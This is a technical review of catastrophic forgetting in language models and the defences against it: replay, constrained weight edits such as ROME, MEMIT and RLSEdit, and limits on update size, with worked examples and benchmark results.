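# Constrained edits and sparse memory finetuning as defences against forgetting in language models

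## How new training overwrites what a language model already knows

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, which number in the billions in current models. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large general corpus. They then train it further, perhaps to follow instructions, prepare it for legal work, or replace an outdated fact. This later training can damage the model's existing knowledge and skills. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of this kind, and researchers described it decades before today's language models existed.

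Training works by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples and measures the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Finally, it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

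Each training update is calculated only from the text in the current batch. If changing a weight helps with a batch of tax law, the update will change it, even if the model also uses that weight to recall the capital of Peru. Whether the model can still recall the capital afterwards is a matter of chance. This does little harm in pretraining, because the corpus is mixed and text about Peru soon appears again. When the model is later trained on a narrow set of examples, that text doesn't reappear, so the loss isn't corrected.

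### From addition facts to language models

Accounts of the problem usually begin with an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989), which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by 15 trials.

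People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but in comparable experiments they lose them gradually. McCloskey and Cohen therefore distinguished interference in general from catastrophic interference. Interference occurs when an update affects inputs it was not meant to change, because those inputs use the same parameters. Some interference is normal in any network with shared weights, but it becomes catastrophic forgetting when the network loses much of what it had learned.

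French attributed forgetting to the same feature that makes these networks useful, their use of one set of weights for all inputs. Shared weights let a network apply what it learns from one example to similar ones, but they also mean that learning something new can damage what it learned before. Several early remedies made the network's internal activity sparse, with only a few units active for each input, so that old and new patterns overlapped less. This reduced forgetting somewhat, but the networks generalized less well to new examples.

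Large language models show the same effect. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Full finetuning, which can change every weight, cut the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test, by 89%. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that finetuning LLaMA-2 7B on mathematics problems substantially lowered its scores on tests of trivia, physical common sense and sentence completion.

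These are hard cases, though, because the training data is narrow and the trivia experiment teaches one fact after another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method that developers use in practice. It found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training on well-mixed data. It is more relevant to feeding a deployed model small pieces of news, which is what most of the defences are for.

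### A feedforward layer as a store of keys and values

To see where the damage comes from, one has to look at where a model keeps its facts. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feedforward layers process the vector at each position separately, and they hold about two-thirds of the parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

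$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Each row of the first matrix, $K$, gives a coefficient that is high when the input $x$ resembles that row. In the simplest case, the function $f$ sets negative coefficients to zero. The output is the sum of the rows of the second matrix, $V$, each multiplied by its coefficient. Geva and colleagues interpret this as a memory in which the rows of $K$ detect patterns and the rows of $V$ hold what should follow.

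They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model. For each of 160 randomly chosen rows of $K$, they collected the 25 training passages that gave the highest coefficient and asked human annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one pattern for every row, such as passages about television shows or phrases ending in "substitutes". The evidence for $V$ is weaker. Even in the upper layers, the token that a row of $V$ most favoured matched the actual next token of its top passage in only about 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would achieve. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's final prediction also differed from the prediction of every single row. A fact is therefore probably not stored in a single row that could be replaced.

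Work on editing uses a simpler version of the same idea. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat only the second matrix as the memory and call it $W$. The key $k$ is the whole vector of coefficients that enters this matrix, the value $v$ is the vector that comes out, and the layer's job is

$$W k = v$$

When the model reads "The Space Needle", the layer receives a key for that subject and returns a value that encodes its properties, including its location in Seattle. (These keys and values are different from those in attention layers.) The matrix has to map all stored keys to their values at once, so it fits them only approximately.

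Meng and colleagues found causal evidence that feedforward layers contribute to factual recall. They corrupted the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, restored one internal component at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. At the last token of the subject, restoring a feedforward layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

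Unlike an ordinary database, which returns an entry only for an exact match, a matrix returns something for any key. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) shows that the result for a new key is a linear combination of the memories already stored. This blending lets the model handle new wordings, but it also means that no one can change one entry and be sure that the rest will stay the same.

### Interference with two keys

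Suppose that keys have only two components. The preserved key, which stands for something the model should keep, is $k_0 = (1, 0)$. The key of the new fact is $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1. To write the new fact, the layer's output for $k_1$ has to shift by some vector $r$, so we need a weight change $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W k_1 = r$. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

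$$\Delta W = r\, k_1^{\top}$$

and its effect on the preserved key is

$$\Delta W k_0 = r\,(0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0) = 0.6\, r$$

Sixty percent of the intended change lands on a fact that nobody meant to touch.

Suppose the layer returns a single number and has weights $W = (3, 0)$. It returns 3 for the preserved key, $(1, 0)$, and 1.8 for the new key, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The smallest change to $W$ that raises the new key's output to 2.8 produces $W = (3.6, 0.8)$, which gives 2.16 + 0.64 = 2.8. The same change raises the preserved key's output from 3 to 3.6.

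Gradient descent on the new example alone also finds the smallest change, because with a squared error every step is a multiple of $r\,k_1^{\top}$. Keeping the weight change small therefore does not by itself protect what the model already knows. The change $\Delta W = 1.25\,r\,(0, 1)$ is a quarter larger than the smallest one, but it has the same effect on the new key and no effect on the preserved one.

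In general the spillover is $r$ times $(k_1 \cdot k_0)/(k_1 \cdot k_1)$, which is zero only if the two keys are at right angles. Real keys can overlap even though they have thousands of components. In the model of Geva and colleagues, a typical input switched on between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. If two unrelated inputs each switched on a random tenth, they would share about 41 units. The coefficients in that model are never negative, so every shared unit adds to the overlap.

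Related subjects should overlap more than unrelated ones, and an edit to one subject does seem to damage facts about related subjects more. Meng and colleagues edited a model to produce the false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. With two earlier editing methods, the model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine.

### Three things an update can damage

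"Forgetting" covers largely unrelated kinds of loss. An update can damage pretrained facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. It can also damage general abilities, such as reasoning, following instructions and writing fluent text, or the facts and tasks added by earlier updates.

A defence against forgetting protects whatever its designers chose to represent the model's existing knowledge. For example, the method of Meng and colleagues estimates which keys matter from a sample of Wikipedia text, which is a reasonable stand-in for encyclopedic facts. The sample doesn't cover a made-up fact introduced by a recent edit unless somebody adds that fact's key to it. It is also unclear how well the sample stands in for reasoning, since the method represents knowledge as a subject, a relation and an object. The sequel, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues,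 2022), acknowledges that this form leaves out mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge.

Further training can weaken some of a model's abilities without reducing its factual knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained further on legal data. The usual scores showed no forgetting, with a rise of 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following. However, the model's multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

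Conversely, a fact sometimes looks lost when it isn't. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised for programming answer a question about US presidents with a reply followed by code, often with the answer buried inside it. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A wrong answer after training may mean that the fact is gone, or only that the old question no longer leads the model to produce it.

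Damage to earlier updates is the easiest kind to overlook, because standard benchmarks don't test what those updates taught. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained one model on seven tasks in a row and compared several places to store the updates. One was a memory table whose rows the model looks up by short sequences of tokens. Another was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, here merged into the model after each task. Merged LoRA retained the learned tasks best, even though it changed the model's internal vectors for general mathematics text by 64%, against 26% for updating only the table. The model rarely reads a task's table rows when it processes general text, but training on later tasks changes rows that earlier tasks also use.

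### Editing, finetuning and how to score them

Two different tasks can cause this overwriting. One is model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to specific questions, without general retraining. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as updating one piece of factual knowledge while keeping irrelevant knowledge intact. The editor knows exactly which association should change and can often compute the weight change from a formula. The number of facts edited ranges from one to several thousand.

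Finetuning, by contrast, trains on many examples of a task. Thede and colleagues used 60,000 for instruction training alone. Training lowers a loss across the examples rather than rewriting a list of associations, and a good result is a skill that no single example contains. This makes it harder to specify what should stay unchanged, because a model that has learned to draft contracts should behave differently on many inputs. The distinction between editing and finetuning is not sharp, since Lin and colleagues used gradient steps to teach 1,000 trivia facts of the kind one would add by editing.

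Editing has three standard measures, which Meng and colleagues explain with the false fact that Michael Jordan plays baseball:

- **Efficacy** is whether the edit works on its own prompt, so that the model now prefers "baseball" to "basketball".
- **Generalization** is whether it also works on paraphrases, such as "What sport does he play professionally?"
- **Specificity** is whether nearby facts stay as they were. Kobe Bryant should still play basketball.

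The measured damage depends greatly on how closely the tested facts are related to the edited one. Meng and colleagues found that an older test, which measured specificity on randomly chosen unrelated facts, detected little damage because the unintended changes mostly affect neighbouring subjects. Their own dataset, CounterFact, tests those neighbouring subjects. On CounterFact, plain finetuning of one layer of the model GPT-J reached 100% efficacy but reduced specificity from 83.0% to 10.3%.

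Researchers usually check for forgetting after finetuning by testing the model on a held-out benchmark, which measures abilities that the update was not meant to change. The trivia experiment used NaturalQuestions as its held-out benchmark.

A retention score means little alone, because a model that never changes has perfect retention. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, GPT-J scored 83.5 on specificity and 15.2 on efficacy before any edits. After 10,000 edits with MEND, a method in which a second network computes the weight changes, it scored 83.0 and 15.7. Specificity stayed high because MEND had left the model nearly unchanged. Finetuning on the 10,000 edits raised efficacy to 99.4 but lowered specificity to 46.9, and the model's text became badly repetitive. Meng and colleagues therefore combine efficacy, specificity and a third measure in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one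 of them is low. The unedited model's harmonic mean is 22.4.

Researchers disagree about whether learning new material must always make a model forget some of what it knew. Lin and colleagues call the trade-off between learning and retention fundamental. Thede and colleagues in effect agree, because they found that regularizing the whole model reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the intended benefit of the training. But Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model with spare capacity can learn new material and keep its old predictions, provided that the training objective includes some signal about the old data.

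The paper's clearest evidence comes from two small models finetuned on Spanish. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and had little spare capacity left, so it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This is persuasive evidence for the mechanism, but forgetting may still be a problem in practice, because developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, well past the point where the trade-off returned. Most of the experiments also used only one new task and models with at most 46 million parameters.

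### Replay and its costs

The "signal about the old data" that Marek and colleagues have in mind is replay, which means mixing old data into the new training. The program minimises

$$L_{total} = L_{new} + \lambda L_{replay}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old data counts. The replay term can be the ordinary loss on old text. It can also be a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities on that text have moved from those of the original model. In terms of the two keys, replay puts $k_0$ back into the batch, and a weight change that disturbs its output now raises the loss.

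Replay works well against forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay with stand-in data cut forgetting about threefold, and adding a light KL penalty cut it more than sevenfold, with no loss in learning the new task. Replay can also help the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that mixing in general text made a small model use its scarce target data up to 1.87 times as efficiently. Replay is therefore a strong competitor to methods designed to avoid forgetting without it.

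The obvious drawback of rehearsing old data is the extra computation. Kotha and Liang note that if a fraction $\rho$ of the training steps goes to old data, training needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, which is twice as many when $\rho$ is one half and ten times as many when it is nine-tenths. They consider this acceptable for finetuning, which is rarely limited by compute. That is reasonable for a single run, but less so for a model that takes in corrections every day, because adding even a one-sentence fact would mean training again on a sample of all the earlier data. Lin and colleagues argue that the more a model has learned, the more data it has to rehearse, and that current models have already been through several rounds of training, each with its own data.

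Pretraining corpora are also hard to access, because they are huge and, for most open-weight models, not public. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a favourable case. The developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public, so they could mix the original examples with text that the unmodified model had generated.

Marek and colleagues replayed only text that the model had generated itself. Given just the marker that begins a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passable imitations of pretraining text. With a KL penalty on these samples, the model learned to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, with almost no drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's public corpus worked equally well under the KL penalty. But training on that text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than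 no replay at all, perhaps because the model was then learning a second new body of text.

Missing data is a weaker objection to replay than it was a few years ago. But rehearsing samples at every update still takes extra computation, and it is hard to know whether the samples cover everything worth keeping. Both problems are most serious when updates are small and frequent.

Constrained edits and sparse memory finetuning both aim to limit forgetting without rehearsing old text at every update. Constrained edits allow only weight changes that leave existing behaviour nearly unchanged. An older relative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Sparse memory finetuning works on models with a memory layer, a large table from which each token reads only a few rows, and writes new knowledge into a small number of rows. Both methods still depend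 on old data, but they mostly use a compact summary of it, such as statistics of its keys or a count of the rows it reads.

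## Edits that are penalised for changing existing knowledge

In the two-key example, different weight changes wrote the same new fact but disturbed the old one by different amounts. ROME (rank-one model editing) and its successor MEMIT, both by Meng and colleagues, favour changes that cause less disturbance. They penalise a weight change according to how far it moves the layer's outputs on a sample of keys from ordinary text, but they do not forbid changes in any direction.

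### How ROME writes one fact

Suppose that someone wants GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME takes four steps.

1. Locate the layer. The tracing experiment described earlier pointed to the middle feedforward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. When Meng and colleagues tried editing at many combinations of layer and token, edits generalized best at that same token, around the 18th layer.
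2. Compute the subject's key. The program puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", runs the model on each, and records the vector that enters the matrix $W$ at the last token. The average of these vectors is the key $k_*$.
3. Optimise the target value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's real output. The weights stay fixed during this search. A KL penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
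4. Solve for the weight change. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the preserved keys, and let $C = K_0K_0^{\top}$. Among all matrices that return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$, ROME takes the one that changes the outputs on $K_0$ least:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily and towards those it uses little.

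Penalising changes to existing knowledge works well for single edits. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 on efficacy and 99.1 on generalization, and specificity fell only from 83.0 to 78.9.

### MEMIT's formula and where it comes from

ROME's exact constraint covers one association. To write thousands at once, Meng and colleagues replaced the constraint with a second squared error, so that MEMIT can miss a target slightly if hitting it would do too much damage elsewhere. Put the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$, and let $R_1 = V_1 - WK_1$ be the gap between the targets and the layer's current outputs. The weight change $\Delta$ then minimises

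$$\|\Delta K_1 - R_1\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the preserved keys. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

$$(\Delta K_1 - R_1)K_1^{\top} + \lambda\,\Delta K_0K_0^{\top} = 0$$

and collecting the terms in $\Delta$ gives MEMIT's update:

$$\Delta = R_1K_1^{\top}\,(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

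Meng and colleagues derive this formula in slightly more steps. They assume that pretraining has already minimised the squared error on the old associations, and then add the new associations to the same minimisation problem.

The factor $R_1$ contains the shift needed for each new fact, and multiplying it by $K_1^{\top}$ attaches each shift to its key. If the keys have length 1, $R_1K_1^{\top}$ is the sum of the smallest-change edits from the two-key example. In the inverse, the $\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}$ term shrinks this sum along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, while the $K_1K_1^{\top}$ term corrects for overlap between the new keys, so that two similar facts in one batch don't both add a full-sized change.

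Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in pretraining. MEMIT therefore estimates the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of text and multiplies it by $\lambda$, typically 15,000. This average is a single square matrix, so later edits don't need the sampled text.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a target vector for the last of these layers, then updates the layers in order, starting with the lowest. At each step it divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet updated, so layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 all that is left. It recomputes the keys after each update because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

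After making 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 on efficacy and 88.6 on generalization. Specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7, while finetuning lowered it to 46.9. But MEMIT calculated all the edits together, which is much easier than making them one after another.

### The penalty in the two-key example

Take the same new key as before, $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the same intended shift $r$. Let $K_0K_0^{\top} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, which means that ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second only a little. With $\lambda = 1$, MEMIT's formula gives

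$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(0.6,\; 8)}{7.76} \approx r\,(0.077,\; 1.031)$$

The effect on the new key is $0.6 \times 0.077 + 0.8 \times 1.031 \approx 0.87$, so the edit reaches 87% of its target. The squared disturbance to the preserved keys is $(0.077^2 \times 1 + 1.031^2 \times 0.1)|r|^2 \approx 0.112|r|^2$, compared with $0.424|r|^2$ for the unpenalised edit $r\,(0.6, 0.8)$.

In the numerical example, the weights were $(3, 0)$ and the edit had to raise the new key's output from 1.8 to 2.8. The penalised edit raises it to 2.67. It also raises the output for the preserved key $(1, 0)$ from 3 to 3.08, compared with 3.6 under the unpenalised edit.

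Raising $\lambda$ makes the edit gentler and weaker:

| Edit | Share of target reached | Squared disturbance, in units of $\lvert r\rvert^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 100% | 0.424 |
| $\lambda$ close to 0 (ROME) | 100% | 0.148 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 99% | 0.144 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 87% | 0.112 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 40% | 0.024 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 6% | 0.0006 |

Most of the benefit appears even when $\lambda$ is close to zero. For a single key, $\lambda$ only scales the edit, and $C^{-1}k_1$ alone determines its direction. Scaling the unpenalised edit back to 87% of its target would still cause a disturbance of $0.322|r|^2$, nearly three times MEMIT's.

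Suresh and Hariharan (2026) wrongly state in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that MEMIT's objective has no term protecting what the model already knows. Their paper replicates AlphaEdit, a later method that projects each edit away from the directions stored facts use. They print MEMIT's formula with $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity matrix, where $\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}$ should be. For a single edit, that version would only scale the unpenalised edit down. The objective in the MEMIT paper includes a sum of squared errors over the old keys, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) also finds a preservation part in both ROME and MEMIT. The mistake doesn't affect Suresh and Hariharan's measurements of AlphaEdit, which they made with its official code.

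### Why small disturbances add up

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one. MEMIT's penalty covers only the current change, not how far earlier edits have already moved the layer. The squared size of the combined disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits if the individual disturbances are unrelated, and with the square of that number if they all point the same way. At $0.112|r|^2$ each, a hundred edits would total $11.2|r|^2$ in the first case and $1{,}120|r|^2$ in the second. Earlier edits are even less protected, because their keys aren't in $K_0$.

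Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts. At first nearly every new edit worked, but specificity declined, earlier edits gradually disappeared and scores on ordinary language tasks slowly fell. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost almost all of its earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and new edits stopped working.

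ROME's sudden collapse was traced to individual "disabling edits", which moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. Such an edit wrecked the model even when it was the first one made. MEMIT lasted longer, until about 1,400 single edits on GPT-J. The fact that broke the model at that point did no such harm when it was edited first, which suggests that the damage had built up over the sequence.

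*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes the edits that disable a model to ROME's original code, and reports 5,000 sequential edits on GPT-J without a collapse after reimplementing it. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that, in the cases that caused collapse, the subject's key was very different when random text came before the subject. ROME's formula divides by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive if the same key appears in both places. If an implementation mixes two different keys, the divisor can come close to zero and the update can become very large. Using the prefixed key throughout kept the models stable, but the edits in these cases then often failed on prompts without a prefix. The sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence against ROME's mathematics, though a bug in ROME does not explain MEMIT's failure.

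A year later, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, studied how editing changes the weights. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Under MEMIT, the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew to more than ten times its original value, and under AlphaEdit it doubled. The norms in the other layers stayed the same.

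This growth matters because a transformer adds the outputs of all its layers together, so if the outputs of a few layers become much larger, they outweigh the others. Before editing, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total size of these outputs. After the MEMIT edits it accounted for almost 40%, and the five edited layers together for 85%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is partly how the edits succeed, since the edited layers can override the rest of the model's contribution. It would also explain why unrelated abilities suffer.

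### Limits on the size of a change

One way to protect existing knowledge is to cap the size of each update. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) finetuned BERT, an early transformer, on altered facts while preventing any weight from moving more than a fixed amount. Without this limit, the model forgot the facts that were supposed to stay the same, even when training changed only one block of layers. With the limit, training a single block gave good accuracy on both altered and unaltered facts, as long as few facts were altered.

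With this limit, the model learns the wording of an edit better than the fact. In the ROME experiments on GPT-J, finetuning scored 78.6 on specificity with the limit and 10.3 without it, and efficacy stayed above 99. But generalization fell from 96.6 to 47.9, so the new answer failed on about half of the paraphrases.

Two other methods trim an update after an editor has computed it. One of them, RECT, sets the update's smaller entries to zero, which limits the share of weights that change. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), keeping the top 40% of entries worked better than keeping a random 40%, and protected general abilities in most of the tasks tested. Keeping only 20% could remove part of the new fact.

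PRUNE, from *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), limits the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any input. When this ratio is large, a small change in the input can produce a disproportionate change in the output. A sharp rise in the condition number often accompanied a rapid loss of general abilities. PRUNE does little harm to the edits themselves at a small scale. After 100 ROME edits, 99% still worked on their own prompts and 92% on paraphrases.

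RECT and PRUNE both fail over long sequences of single edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) tested them on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, using a strict measure of efficacy that requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction. RECT scored 84.0 and PRUNE 88.0 after 300 edits, but both scored zero after 5,000. Trimming each update slows the accumulation of changes, but each new update is still computed without any record of the previous ones.

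Gupta and colleagues instead added a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|^2$, to MEMIT's objective. This adds $\lambda_n I$ to the matrix that the formula inverts. They also stopped optimising each target value as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. Ordinary MEMIT goes on well beyond that point: it gave edited facts an average probability of 77% on Llama-3-8B, whereas the unedited model gives facts it already knows 49%. After 10,000 edits, the results were:

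| Method on Llama-3-8B | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

ENCORE also kept the model's scores on six general language tasks close to their original level. This is better evidence that weight growth causes the damage than the correlation between growing norms and failing models, because here limiting the growth reduced the damage. But weight growth can't be the whole explanation. The same penalty helped AlphaEdit and a batched version of ROME much less. On its own, it also didn't make Llama-3's text less repetitive, which happened only with early stopping.

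*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) limits growth at an earlier step. It rescales each target value to a length typical of the original model before solving for the weight change. This delayed degradation more than fourfold on average. The paper reports no clear degradation over 20,877 CounterFact edits made one at a time.

### Adding past edits to the penalty

MEMIT can also treat its own earlier edits as knowledge to preserve. For the $t$-th edit, with key $k_t$ and intended shift $r_t$, the update becomes

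$$\Delta_t = r_tk_t^{\top}\Big(k_tk_t^{\top} + \sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^{\top} + \lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The sum over $s$ is the history term, which penalises any change in the layer's outputs for the keys of past edits. The program can store this term as one matrix and add $k_tk_t^{\top}$ to it after each edit.

Suppose a second edit follows the one in the two-key example, with key $k_2 = (0, 1)$ and the same intended shift $r$. Without the history term, the second edit reaches 91% of its target but moves the output for $k_1$ by $0.73r$, which badly disturbs the first edit. The history term roughly halves that disturbance, to $0.37r$, but the second edit then reaches only 64% of its target, because two dimensions leave little room to avoid $k_1$. With the history term, the total squared disturbance to the preserved keys after both edits also falls, from $0.38|r|^2$ to $0.30|r|^2$.

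That last result is less obvious, since the history term doesn't mention the preserved keys. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation in the form of a theorem. Write $\Delta_t^{(A)}$ for the updates without the history term and $\Delta_t^{(B)}$ for those with it. For any sequence of more than one edit,

$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{(B)}\Big\|_F < \Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{(A)}\Big\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the norm described above. The idea of the proof is that the history term steers each new update away from directions that earlier edits used, so the updates reinforce one another less. In the example, the norm of the total change falls from $1.94|r|$ to $1.67|r|$.

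The theorem assumes that edits don't conflict, so no two weight changes point in opposing directions ($\langle\Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle_F \ge 0$ for every pair). This excludes sequences in which a later edit partly undoes an earlier one. The theorem also bounds the total weight change, which is only an indirect measure of damage. The inequality is strict only if some edits overlap, because the two formulas give identical updates when $k_s^{\top}(K_0K_0^{\top})^{-1}k_t = 0$ for every pair of keys.

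After 2,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 95.6% with the history term and zero without it, and the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU was 59.8 with it and 10.0 without it. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) notes that editors without such a term typically corrupt a model within a few hundred single edits. Limiting MEMIT's weight changes in other ways is a poor substitute. When Liu and colleagues doubled $\lambda$ to 30,000 or replaced the past keys with random ones, the total weight change was smaller, but the edits worked less well.

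The protection fails when edits share a key. Liu and colleagues moved the edit from the last token of the subject to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with the history term, efficacy on Llama-3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000. Several edits to one subject cause the same problem in ROME and MEMIT, which compute the key from the subject alone. A new birthplace and a new employer for the same person therefore have the same key, and a matrix can return only one value for it. CounterFact mostly avoids the problem because its edits generally concern different subjects, but a real stream of news would often return to the same people and companies.

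Even with distinct subjects, the history term doesn't stop the drift completely. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, derives upper bounds on the size of the weights. Without a history term, each update can be as large as the last, so the bound rises linearly with the number of edits, $t$. With one, the matrix in the formula grows roughly in proportion to $t$, so the $t$-th update is at most about a constant divided by $t$, and the bound grows like the logarithm of $t$. These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that the keys cover every direction and that the intended shifts stay bounded.

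The drawback of smaller updates is that new facts become harder to write as past edits accumulate. With $\lambda$ at 15,000 and keys of similar size, 15,000 past edits would carry about as much weight in the penalty as all of the pretrained knowledge.

### RLSEdit: solving for the whole sequence

The remaining drift raises the question of what the weights ought to be after $t$ edits. RLSEdit, which Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, introduce, defines them as the solution to one problem covering the whole sequence. With $W_0$ for the original weights and $V_0 = W_0K_0$ for their outputs on the preserved keys, it minimises

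$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2 + \nu\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The three terms measure the error on all edits so far, the disturbance to the preserved keys, and the distance from the original weights. Unlike MEMIT's penalty, the last two are always measured against the original model, so they still penalise disturbance caused by earlier edits.

Solving this from scratch after every edit would be slow. Recursive least squares, a standard technique from signal processing, gives the same answer one step at a time:

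$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (V_t - W_{t-1}K_t)\,K_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + K_tK_t^{\top}$$

RLSEdit starts from $A_0 = \lambda K_0K_0^{\top} + \nu I$. It stores $A_t^{-1}$ and corrects it after each batch by solving a system only as large as the batch, so the computation per edit doesn't grow with the number of past edits. In timing tests, RLSEdit computed its updates 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as AlphaEdit.

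This recursion is very close to MEMIT with a history term, and identical to it if $\nu$ is zero and the intended shift is the gap between the target and the current output. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives an equivalent rule and proves that after every edit it gives the same weights as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. The upper bound on the weights then no longer depends on the number of edits, although rounding errors can still accumulate.

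Wang and colleagues tested RLSEdit on 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
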